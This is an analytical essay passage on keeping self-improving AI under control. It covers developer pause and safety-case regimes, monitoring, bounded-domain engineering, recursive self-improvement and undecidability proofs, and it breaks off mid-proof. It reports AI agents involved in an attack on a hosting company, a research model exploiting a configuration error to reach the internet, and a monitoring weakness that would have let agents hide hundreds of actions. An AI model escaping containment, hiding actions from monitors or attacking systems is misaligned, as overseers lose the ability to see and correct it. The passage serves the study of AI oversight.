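Cortese, a scholar affiliated with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that people would be safest if they and a self-improving AI stayed approximately equal. He therefore proposes that the AI should have to raise human intelligence before each new round of its own improvement. But this would limit the AI's progress to the pace at which human biology can change, and a developer who left out the requirement would soon be ahead. The AI would also have to preserve the requirement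 every time it changed itself.

Equality may matter less than the objection assumes. Most armies could overpower the civilian governments that command them, yet in many countries the army obeys. Governments divide command, control the budget and rely on the soldiers' loyalty. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because coups happen and soldiers are people with families and friends among the citizens they might attack.

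A better reply is that people have powers over software that no government has over its citizens. They can copy an AI system and test the copy in many staged situations, decide which files and networks it can reach, and restore an earlier version if a new one behaves badly. These powers could make up for a considerable difference in ability between people and the system, provided it cannot escape the restrictions or hide its behaviour during the tests.

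Bieger and colleagues would use such powers early, while the system is still weak. They expect an AI to go from harmless to threatening in more than one step, which would give people a chance to intervene. They also doubt that an AI would readily risk a bid for power, since it would know that it makes mistakes and could not rule out that a stronger AI was watching. However, they imagined a machine that starts out like a baby and might not yet be able to read. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone gives them a task, so much of the period when intervention should be easy has passed by then.

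The reply therefore holds only while people and their tools keep enough of an advantage to enforce the limits. That depends partly on how fast developers build more capable systems and what they require of themselves before each step.

### Conditions for continuing to train

OpenAI repeatedly stopped and restarted work on its most capable models in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built for long tasks, which then failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access. On the governance view, people keep control of AI systems in this way, by correcting failures they did not foresee. This approach depends on the early failures being small enough to correct.

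OpenAI applied stricter conditions in August, after its agents had been involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the company was holding back its largest planned training run so that it could first use smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and collect more evidence that it acts as people intend.

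OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Stopping the agent when in doubt helps with the problem of reviewers who approve everything. It only partly answers the objection about speed, because an agent can do a great deal in half an hour.

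The blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that by late September OpenAI had a more general proposal, which set out how a developer could make a safety case for training a new model. OpenAI was trying to put this into practice, he wrote. He was not sure it would be enough, but thought full implementation would be a great improvement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries.

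A safety case for training has to be made before training starts, because a model can do harm before its release. That same month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. But the model does not yet exist when developers make this case. They can use evidence from smaller models, although a larger one may behave differently, so much of the case has to rest on containment and checks during training.

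In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, and it believes the most capable models should have no live internet access at that stage. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

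Such conditions bind only the company that adopts them, so a competitor could gain by skipping them. Writing for OpenAI in September, Lehane (2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

Someone other than the developer also needs to check a safety case. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A safety case that relied on that monitoring would have been mistaken. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness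 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

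## The view that AI should be kept to bounded domains

A company writing a safety case for its driverless taxis knows what the cars are for, which streets they will use and what a crash looks like. OpenAI knows less about a model when it starts training it. People who want to keep AI to bounded domains think the taxi company's kind of knowledge lets engineers estimate risks they could otherwise only guess at.

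Supporters of this view also argue that even a bounded system's worst failure would do limited harm. A driverless taxi can kill its passengers and people nearby, and a bad software update could cause crashes across a whole fleet. But people could still take the cars off the road and fix the fault. Engineers can therefore learn from failures, which is how they made lifts and aircraft safer.

### Safety engineering for a driverless taxi

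*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo decides whether a new version of its driving system may carry passengers. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is the industry's definition of safety, and it allows some risk to remain. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Waymo, so this is the company's own account.

The engineers list hazards in the vehicle and its equipment, in how it drives, and in how the service is run. A sensor might fail, the software might misjudge a cyclist, or a depot might miss a repair. They also include misuse they can reasonably foresee. For each cause, they estimate how likely it is and the worst harm it could plausibly do. If the resulting risk is above a target, they add protection.

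The company then defines the car's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. These might include certain kinds of road and a maximum amount of rain. Zoox, another robotaxi company, calculates the safety of its cars only within such conditions (Zoox, 2026). A company that excludes dense fog must keep its cars out of fog, but doesn't have to show that they can drive in it.

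Waymo tests its software within these conditions. It simulates conflicts that other road users cause, such as a driver running a red light, and compares the software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It also predicts the number of collisions per million miles and compares it with a human benchmark. Waymo (2020) reports that its cars had by then driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 15 billion in simulation.

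Even so, nobody can list every situation a car might encounter. Waymo therefore tracks how often it discovers new kinds of scenario that could cause serious injury. If the operating conditions stay the same and discoveries become rarer, the engineers have some reason to think few common dangers remain undiscovered, though they learn less about very rare ones.

After release, staff monitor the fleet for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service. The car must also detect when it is leaving its operating conditions, for example when fog thickens during a trip. Since no driver is ready to take over, it must reach a safe state on its own, usually by stopping. A stopped car can also be dangerous, so Favarò and colleagues include target rates for improper stops and stranded cars, and single out those near fast roads.

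Waymo controls later changes by approving one configuration of hardware and software at a time. Its Safety Board decides whether to release a new version, where, how quickly and for how many miles. The limit on miles reduces the harm if engineers have underestimated the crash rate. Suppose they expect one injury crash per million miles, but the true rate is five. The fleet will have about one such crash if the board allows 200,000 miles before its next review, and about 100 if it allows 20 million.

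These steps still require judgement. Zoox says it adds up all the remaining risk in a quantitative framework, whereas Favarò and colleagues say nobody can yet calculate that total for such a complex system. Waymo's reviewers weigh the twelve criteria together, and no single criterion dominates. Waymo does not publish its pass marks in this account, so outsiders need crash records to judge how well the process works.

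### Where the method breaks down

Suppose a company releases a general assistant that can use a computer and write its own programs. One user asks it to file a tax return, and another asks it to repair a clinic's booking system. The company cannot define the assistant's operating conditions, because users can ask it to do anything.

The other steps depend on that definition. Engineers can still name broad hazards, such as leaking data or losing money, but they cannot estimate how likely these are without knowing the tasks. They can test some requests, but next month's may be quite different. A monitor can't detect that the assistant has left its intended range if no such range exists. There is also no single safe state, because stopping is harmless when the assistant is halfway through an email but may corrupt a database it is moving.

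Bounded domains can still be unpredictable. A self-driving taxi might meet a loose horse or a mattress in the road, although nobody listed either in advance. But the car can only steer, brake, accelerate and do a few other things, and slowing down is sensible in most emergencies. Similarly, customers can write anything they like to an agent that can only rebook flights, but the worst it can do is rebook them wrongly.

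Safety engineering can handle an open-ended range of situations if the system can take only a few actions. It is much harder to apply to an agent that writes and runs programs, because each program can combine permitted steps in ways nobody considered. A spending limit would still cap one kind of loss, but would not show that the agent's other actions were acceptably safe.

### Bounded systems that keep learning

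A bounded system can still change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. This is awkward for devices that improve by retraining on new data. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

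1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that each new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. Suppose the original software detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. If tests show that a retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms and still detects at least 88 per cent of emergencies, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

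The plan measures the loss against the original device, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each version only had to come within two points of the previous one, ten updates could lower detection from 90 to 70 per cent without breaking the rule.

In another version of the example, the retrained software can predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, and the manufacturer needs a new application before it can offer them as a use of the device. Likewise, software approved to check the position of feeding tubes may not start detecting collapsed lungs, even if it is just as accurate at that task. A manufacturer can also fall outside its plan by making a listed change but testing it differently than the plan specifies.

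The FDA will consider plans in which the software updates itself, but it regards these as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. It also recommends that any plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same three parts. These are recommendations, but the plans are already in use, and the trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised them through all three of its main routes to market.

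Such plans partly address Behdin and colleagues' concern that a frozen system becomes unsafe as the world changes, because a device can adapt to new patients or equipment while people decide in advance which changes are acceptable. But this works because the manufacturer can say what an improvement would be. Nobody could write the first part of the plan for an assistant free to learn any skill, for the same reason that nobody could define its operating conditions.

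### Four proposals

Advocates of bounded AI disagree about what should be bounded. The earliest of the four proposals discussed here would limit research. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) accepts work that automates human behaviour in a particular domain, such as sorting mail or checking spelling. He considers research towards artificial general intelligence unethical, because a machine that could solve any problem and improve itself might outcompete people at everything and lead to their extinction.

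His second reason is that such a machine might be conscious and suffer in experiments. But later in the same chapter, he argues that machines should have no rights because they cannot feel pain, or because people could design them not to. The two arguments fit poorly together, so his case for the line rests mainly on the risk of extinction.

Yampolskiy wants expert boards, like those that review medical research, to decide whether each project is limited to a domain or might lead to general AI. Projects of the second kind could lose their funding or be partly or completely banned. He would exempt work on safety measures for general AI.

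In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that many AI services, each limited to its own task, could together provide general capability. He calls this "comprehensive AI services", and it includes the service of developing new services. If a hospital needed software to plan its operating theatres, development services would build and test it, and the hospital would receive a planner that could not itself develop AI.

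In the terms used here, an AI service can be bounded without being narrow, because its task can be limited even when its knowledge is broad. Drexler's example is translation, where knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would help a system choose the right words. The task would still end once the text was translated. Such a system might have superhuman knowledge without needing to make plans about the world.

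Recursive improvement would still happen in this arrangement, but across the whole process of research and development instead of inside one agent that rewrites itself. Drexler thinks basic AI research could move quickly with little human guidance, as long as people closely guided the development of applications. But limits on each service do not limit the whole collection, because if people can order any new service, somebody can order a dangerous one. Drexler accepts this, and the risks he lists include services that empower bad actors or help people build dangerous general agents.

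A more recent proposal, Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*, would limit what a system is able to do. The post, which came out of work at Convergence Analysis in early 2025, defines Bounded AI as AI that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and subject to constraints there. Its developers would give it enough ability to be useful, but too little of certain other abilities to be catastrophic. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs would need to understand chemistry, but should be bad at persuading people and unable to copy itself to another computer.

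Mateusz argues that people can interrupt such a system because its effects have an upper limit. This assumes that people will notice the effects before they become unacceptable and can then stop them. Suppose an agent can lose at most £100 an hour, its owner notices once it has lost £200, and a loss of £1,000 would be unacceptable. The owner then has at least eight hours to stop the agent before it loses another £800. If the agent finds a way to lose £10,000 an hour, the owner has less than five minutes to use the same off switch.

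This also means developers have to understand a domain well enough to set the limit. Mateusz therefore rules out domains that are seriously dangerous and poorly understood, such as the automation of AI safety research. Individual parts of that research might still be suitable if people could check the results.

The hardest part of keeping AI to bounded domains is separating useful abilities from dangerous ones. In Mateusz's example, a bounded programming agent must write good software but be unable to plant security flaws on purpose. A programmer who knows how to avoid a flaw usually knows how to create one. Mateusz counts driverless cars and medical research among the domains where benefits and dangers are hard to separate. Waymo, for example, has to make its cars safe even though they are still able to hit people.

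Part of the post's evidence that developers could separate abilities is the uneven performance of language models in early 2025, when one model could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe well. Mateusz was unsure how long this unevenness would last. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is better evidence that a very useful system can have narrow abilities, but it doesn't show that developers could limit a programming agent's abilities to a similarly safe range.

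In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects to AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which is how he describes AGI. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these. For example, a driverless taxi can be autonomous and skilled because it only drives, and a chatbot can be knowledgeable about almost everything if people closely supervise what it does. Aguirre thinks the combination of all three makes people effective and would also allow machines to replace them.

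Aguirre would enforce this mainly through law and limits on computing power. Governments would track how much computation companies use and set hard caps on it, both for training models and for running them. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability and face lighter regulation. He leaves open the possibility that humanity will one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it knows how to do so safely.

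The differences show up in the case of a general language model that can only rebook flights:

| Proposal | What it limits | The flight-rebooking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Research that could lead to general AI | Limited in its use, but a board might have blocked the research behind the model |
| Drexler | The task of each service | Acceptable as one service among many |
| Mateusz | Abilities and effects | Acceptable if the model could not get around its restrictions |
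| Aguirre | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Acceptable because it has little autonomy, if the model was within the computing caps |

Yampolskiy, who appears in this table, also argues that nobody can assure control of general AI. That claim is a good reason to build only AI for limited domains. In 2013 he presented safe self-improvement as a "grand challenge" for researchers, though he noted that some people thought it unsolvable. His later work on controllability is more pessimistic, which strengthens the case for staying with limited domains.

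People can also support bounded AI without thinking that general AI is uncontrollable. They might only think that nobody knows how to control it yet, or that bounded systems would provide most of the benefits at much less risk. Supporters of bounded AI disagree with those who want to build general systems now and govern them as they go.

### How vague the line is

Critics object that nobody can say where a bounded domain ends. The research that led to chatbots, for example, trained language models to predict the next piece of text, and in 2013 one of Yampolskiy's boards could reasonably have put that work in the same class as his own example of spellchecking. The danger would have become clear only after researchers made the models much larger and found that they could do many other things.

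Mateusz's examples have a similar problem. One is an assistant whose nominal domain is whatever non-specialist computer work its user wants done, which includes a large part of office work. Aguirre's three properties come in degrees, so someone has to decide how much autonomy is too much.

Developers can also exploit a vague line. Mateusz describes this problem in the history of "Tool AI", a term Holden Karnofsky used in 2012 for a system that recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out. Companies that would profit from a more active system have a reason to follow the letter of such a rule and ignore its purpose. A developer could have a person click "approve" on every recommendation and still call the system a tool.

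One reply is that many workable rules have unclear edges. Medical ethics boards decide difficult cases one at a time, and few people conclude from this that the boards should be abolished. Case-by-case review works best when a wrong decision can be corrected later. A wrong decision about a spellchecker with unexpected uses can be corrected, but a wrong decision about research might not be if the results spread quickly and cannot be withdrawn.

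Another reply is to replace the vague property with something people can measure. Aguirre's caps on computation do this, since a training run either exceeds a given number of operations or doesn't. But the number is only a rough guide to danger. If researchers find more efficient methods, a model trained below the cap could be as capable as earlier models trained above it, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. A large weather-forecasting model might also exceed the cap without being general.

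Drexler replies that the range of a system's knowledge can be fuzzy and still bounded. Engineers can check that a translation system receives a text, returns a text and can do nothing else, without listing what it knows about chemistry. The limits then apply to inputs, outputs and resources, which engineers control, rather than to abilities, which they have to infer. A translation can still do harm if it is misleading or if the text is a recipe for a poison, so developers would also need to consider what people do with the output.

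Regulators can also place the burden of uncertainty on the developer. Under an FDA plan, a significant change that is not on the approved list needs a new application, even if it might be harmless. Waymo can likewise exclude any fog in which it is unsure its cars can drive safely. The exact boundary matters less in these cases because too much caution means a delay or a cancelled trip. Mateusz suggests a similar approach for high-risk uses of AI, in which developers would have to specify the system's domain, the abilities it lacks and how they would keep it within that domain.

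This is the best reply for systems that companies want to deploy, though commercial pressure may lead companies to ask for ever wider boundaries. It helps less with research, because a laboratory may learn that a model has become general only by training it, whereas a regulator can hold back a medical device until its manufacturer has tested a new use.

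## Does human-like ability require all three properties?

According to Premise 1, human-like AI must adapt, improve itself and create, all without fixed limits. If human-like ability does not require one of these properties, developers could leave it out and avoid the control problems it brings. They would then have an option besides accepting those problems or restricting AI to bounded domains.

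Saying that human-like AI "must" have a property can mean several things. The property may be part of the definition, so that a system without it would not count as human-like. It may usually accompany human-like ability without being part of the definition. Or it may be something that people choose to have a capable system do.

### Adaptation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise to those tasks. He argued that skill alone shows little about intelligence, because developers can increase it by adding training data or building in what they know. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge of card games and reach the same standard at a new one, but one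 needs ten games and the other ten million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent, and a program that could not learn at all would have no intelligence, however well it played.

Chollet's definition doesn't specify where a system stores what it learns. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is more specific. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it tests for ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score. One of them is storing long-term memories, so a system that did everything else perfectly but forgot each conversation would score at most 90 per cent. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for long-term memory storage.

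A person with severe amnesia can still solve a crossword or follow an argument, so losing lasting memory does not remove intelligence in the ordinary sense. But a lawyer who forgot the case every evening could not do the job. Much intellectual work takes weeks or months, so human-like AI needs some lasting record of what it has learned, though it is less clear that this record has to be in its weights.

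ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, shows how much a system can learn while its weights stay fixed. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, first tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with those people.

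ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent depending on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses older material when the record grows long.

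The two best scores came from runs with different amounts of reasoning. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the other harness, so the gap is still almost as large.

OpenAI had described a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. The Standard harness compares different companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows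 what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

Other software can apparently have the same effect. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, says Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, against 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. This is the vendor's own figure, and a harness that supplies extra tools may perform part of the task itself.

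With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. But Chollet's definition also accounts for prior knowledge, and counting actions doesn't measure what the model learned in training. The games also have fixed rules and goals, unlike most jobs, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

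Human-like AI must be adaptable by definition, because it has to learn work that nobody prepared it for. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it can do much of this learning within a session, and a file of notes could carry some of it into the next. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A radiologist learns to recognise tumours by looking at thousands of scans, and reading a colleague's notes would not replace that practice. If much intellectual work is like this, human-like AI may need changes to its weights, though developers could make those changes between releases and test each new version.

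Learning that stays outside the weights is easier to undo, because an operator can end a session or delete a memory file and return to the system that engineers tested. But what the system has learned may be harder to inspect. Astra, for example, did best when it kept its private reasoning, which ARC Prize could not see.

### Creativity

The usual definition of creativity requires novelty and value, and Soros and colleagues note that some researchers add surprise, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Boden also divided creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a good metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within existing rules, as when a chess player discovers an opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas that were impossible under the old ones. Nineteenth-century mathematicians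 did this when they gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

Most intellectual work needs only the first two kinds of creativity. A lawyer combines precedents and a programmer looks for a faster way to sort data, but few people transform their field. A system could do most human intellectual work without transformational creativity. Deutsch would not accept it as an AGI, because he thinks an AGI must be able to create new explanations. But even radical ideas do not require unlimited powers of action. The mathematicians who changed geometry, for example, needed little more than pen and paper.

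Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI, at least, has to be open-ended. In their definition, an observer watches a system produce a series of results and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting result number T after seeing the first t results. The system has to satisfy two conditions:

1. **Novelty.** For every t and every later result T, there is a still later result T′ that is harder to predict, so L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
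2. **Learnability.** Seeing more of the series makes any later result easier to predict, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise soon fails the first condition, because the observer learns the pattern of the noise and has nothing more to discover. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels stays novel but fails the second condition, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

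Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI would have to be capable of open-ended invention, because people and societies accumulate knowledge this way and superhuman AI would by definition outperform people at a wide range of tasks. They also doubt that developers could supply this ability with a larger fixed set of training data, since a system has to adapt to what an observer has already seen to keep producing things that are new to that observer. They allow that a model might adapt through its context, without changes to its weights.

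The argument is weaker for human-like AI. Societies have produced new knowledge for centuries, but each researcher works for a few decades and relies on other people to suggest problems and find mistakes. A machine could match one researcher without matching a society. Hughes and colleagues also recognise open-endedness that lasts for a limited time. For example, AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, produced new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. A system that matched a researcher would have to keep producing novelty for much longer than a month, but not indefinitely.

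Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence that people could not understand or learn anything from would not be open-ended for them, however inventive it was. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a reason to design systems that help people keep up.

Mathematics offers a direct test of whether present models can find something new. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. One problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For each problem, a model must prove or disprove a statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

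In the first round, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Astra found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. With larger budgets, repeated attempts and different setups, it solved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Its 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

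These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch does not count outside solutions towards any model's score.

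Even two solutions show that a model can produce new and valuable results under tight limits. People chose the problem, the model had no internet access, and the checker accepted only a proof or disproof of the exact statement. The attempts do not show whether a model could choose a problem worth solving, which is also part of a mathematician's job.

The definition of human-like AI includes some creativity, since people often have to solve problems that nobody has solved before. It does not require unlimited creativity. Unlimited creativity may accompany superhuman ability, as Hughes and colleagues argue, but a system can do a great deal of creative work on problems that people set.

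### Self-improvement

Good's ultraintelligent machine could design better machines because it surpassed people at all intellectual work. Human-like AI only has to do most intellectual work, so AI research could be among the tasks it can't do. But a system that could write software, run experiments and analyse the results would almost certainly be able to do some AI research.

Ability is not enough, however. A surgeon who can remove an appendix also needs an operating theatre, the patient's consent and a reason to operate. Similarly, an AI system that could improve itself would need three more things:

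- **Opportunity.** It would need computing power, data and usually access to its own code or weights. The AI system that Conitzer asked to train a language model had only an ordinary user's resources, but he points out that a few better algorithms might let an AI train a model more capable than itself.
- **Permission.** Its developer would have to allow the work. A system might also act without permission, as OpenAI's research model did when it used a configuration error to reach the internet.
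- **Motive.** An instruction from its developer would be enough. It might also have a goal that a more capable version would serve better.

A company could use a human-like AI as a translator without ever giving it the computing power or access it would need to train a successor, and the AI would still be human-like. Conversely, systems with much less general ability already change themselves. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of research on recursive self-improvement, describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights. Its score on unfamiliar mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

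### How much AI research AI now does

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on what the term means. OpenAI uses it for AI speeding up the development of future AI, which the company says is already happening. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, says the term often refers to full automation, where no human intervention is needed. Pu and colleagues require the system to revise the procedure by which it improves, but people may still approve the changes. A programmer using AI to write code for the next model would meet OpenAI's definition but not the other two.

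Measures of AI-led research also differ in what they count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

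OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help:

| Work a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. OpenAI cautions that part of the overall improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve.

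Completing tasks is also different from deciding what to research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, from January to August, OpenAI's use of agents grew in several of six research phases, but high-level planning remained rare. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that their work may need substantial correction even when it looks finished.

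This may be starting to change. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that some first-stage researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

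AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, according to Huxiu, but only 11.9 per cent of proposed code changes involved little human interaction. The second figure is better evidence of how much people still supervise AI, because the first measures how much of the typing it has taken over.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the overall rate of progress at Anthropic for 11 weeks. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This rate is uncertain, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times in his summary of the study (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was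 also uncertain. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself.

Outside checks of this kind are useful because the developers who automate their own research also judge how dangerous that is. Anthropic argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

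### Whether the process sustains itself

AI that speeds up AI research does not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes research faster, but the next one may be harder to find. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work, it will arrive in three quarters of the time, and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much work, it will take 1.5 times as long to arrive, and progress will slow down even though AI is doing more of the research.

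METR's estimate of past acceleration fits both possibilities, because research speeds up at first in either case. The study also looked for bottlenecks and, according to CNA, found no convincing evidence of major ones that could slow progress over the next year. AISI thinks progress could slow down or speed up.

One possible obstacle is the cost of checking whether a proposed change is an improvement. Huxiu cites research in which verification took between 75 and 94 per cent of the cost of self-improvement. If AI produces ideas much faster but testing them takes as long as before, testing will limit the rate of improvement. Better AI might also make testing cheaper, but some experiments require training a large model and waiting for the result.

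The ability to contribute to AI research therefore usually accompanies human-like ability, but people choose whether to use it for recursive self-improvement (RSI), as long as they can withhold the necessary computing power and access. Companies are making different choices, at least in public. OpenAI says nobody should take its measurements as a sign that it intends to pursue full RSI, while Conitzer describes a new company, Recursive, that is devoted to it. In the blog post *2027*, about the pace of AI development, therandomarchivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Competition may well lead somebody to take the risk, but that would be because of how companies behave, not because human-like AI has to improve itself.

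## What the undecidability proofs rule out

Some researchers think people could not be sure of controlling a human-like AI even if its developer did not let it improve itself, because no general method can check whether a program is safe. They base this on undecidability proofs from the 1930s and 1950s. If the argument is correct, safety problems are unavoidable whatever companies choose to build.

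In 1936, Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program could always predict this correctly. Somebody could then write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program cannot exist.

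Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints the letter X. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how the code is written, such as whether a program has more than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting them.

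### A perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem

Whether a program harms people is a question about what it does, so Rice's theorem applies. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove this case directly. They begin by supposing that somebody has a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and input and always works out correctly whether running the program would harm anyone. Its owner could use it to solve the halting problem:

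1. Choose any program, T, and any input for it.
2. Write a new program that starts by running T on that input, cut off from the outside world so that this part cannot harm anyone.
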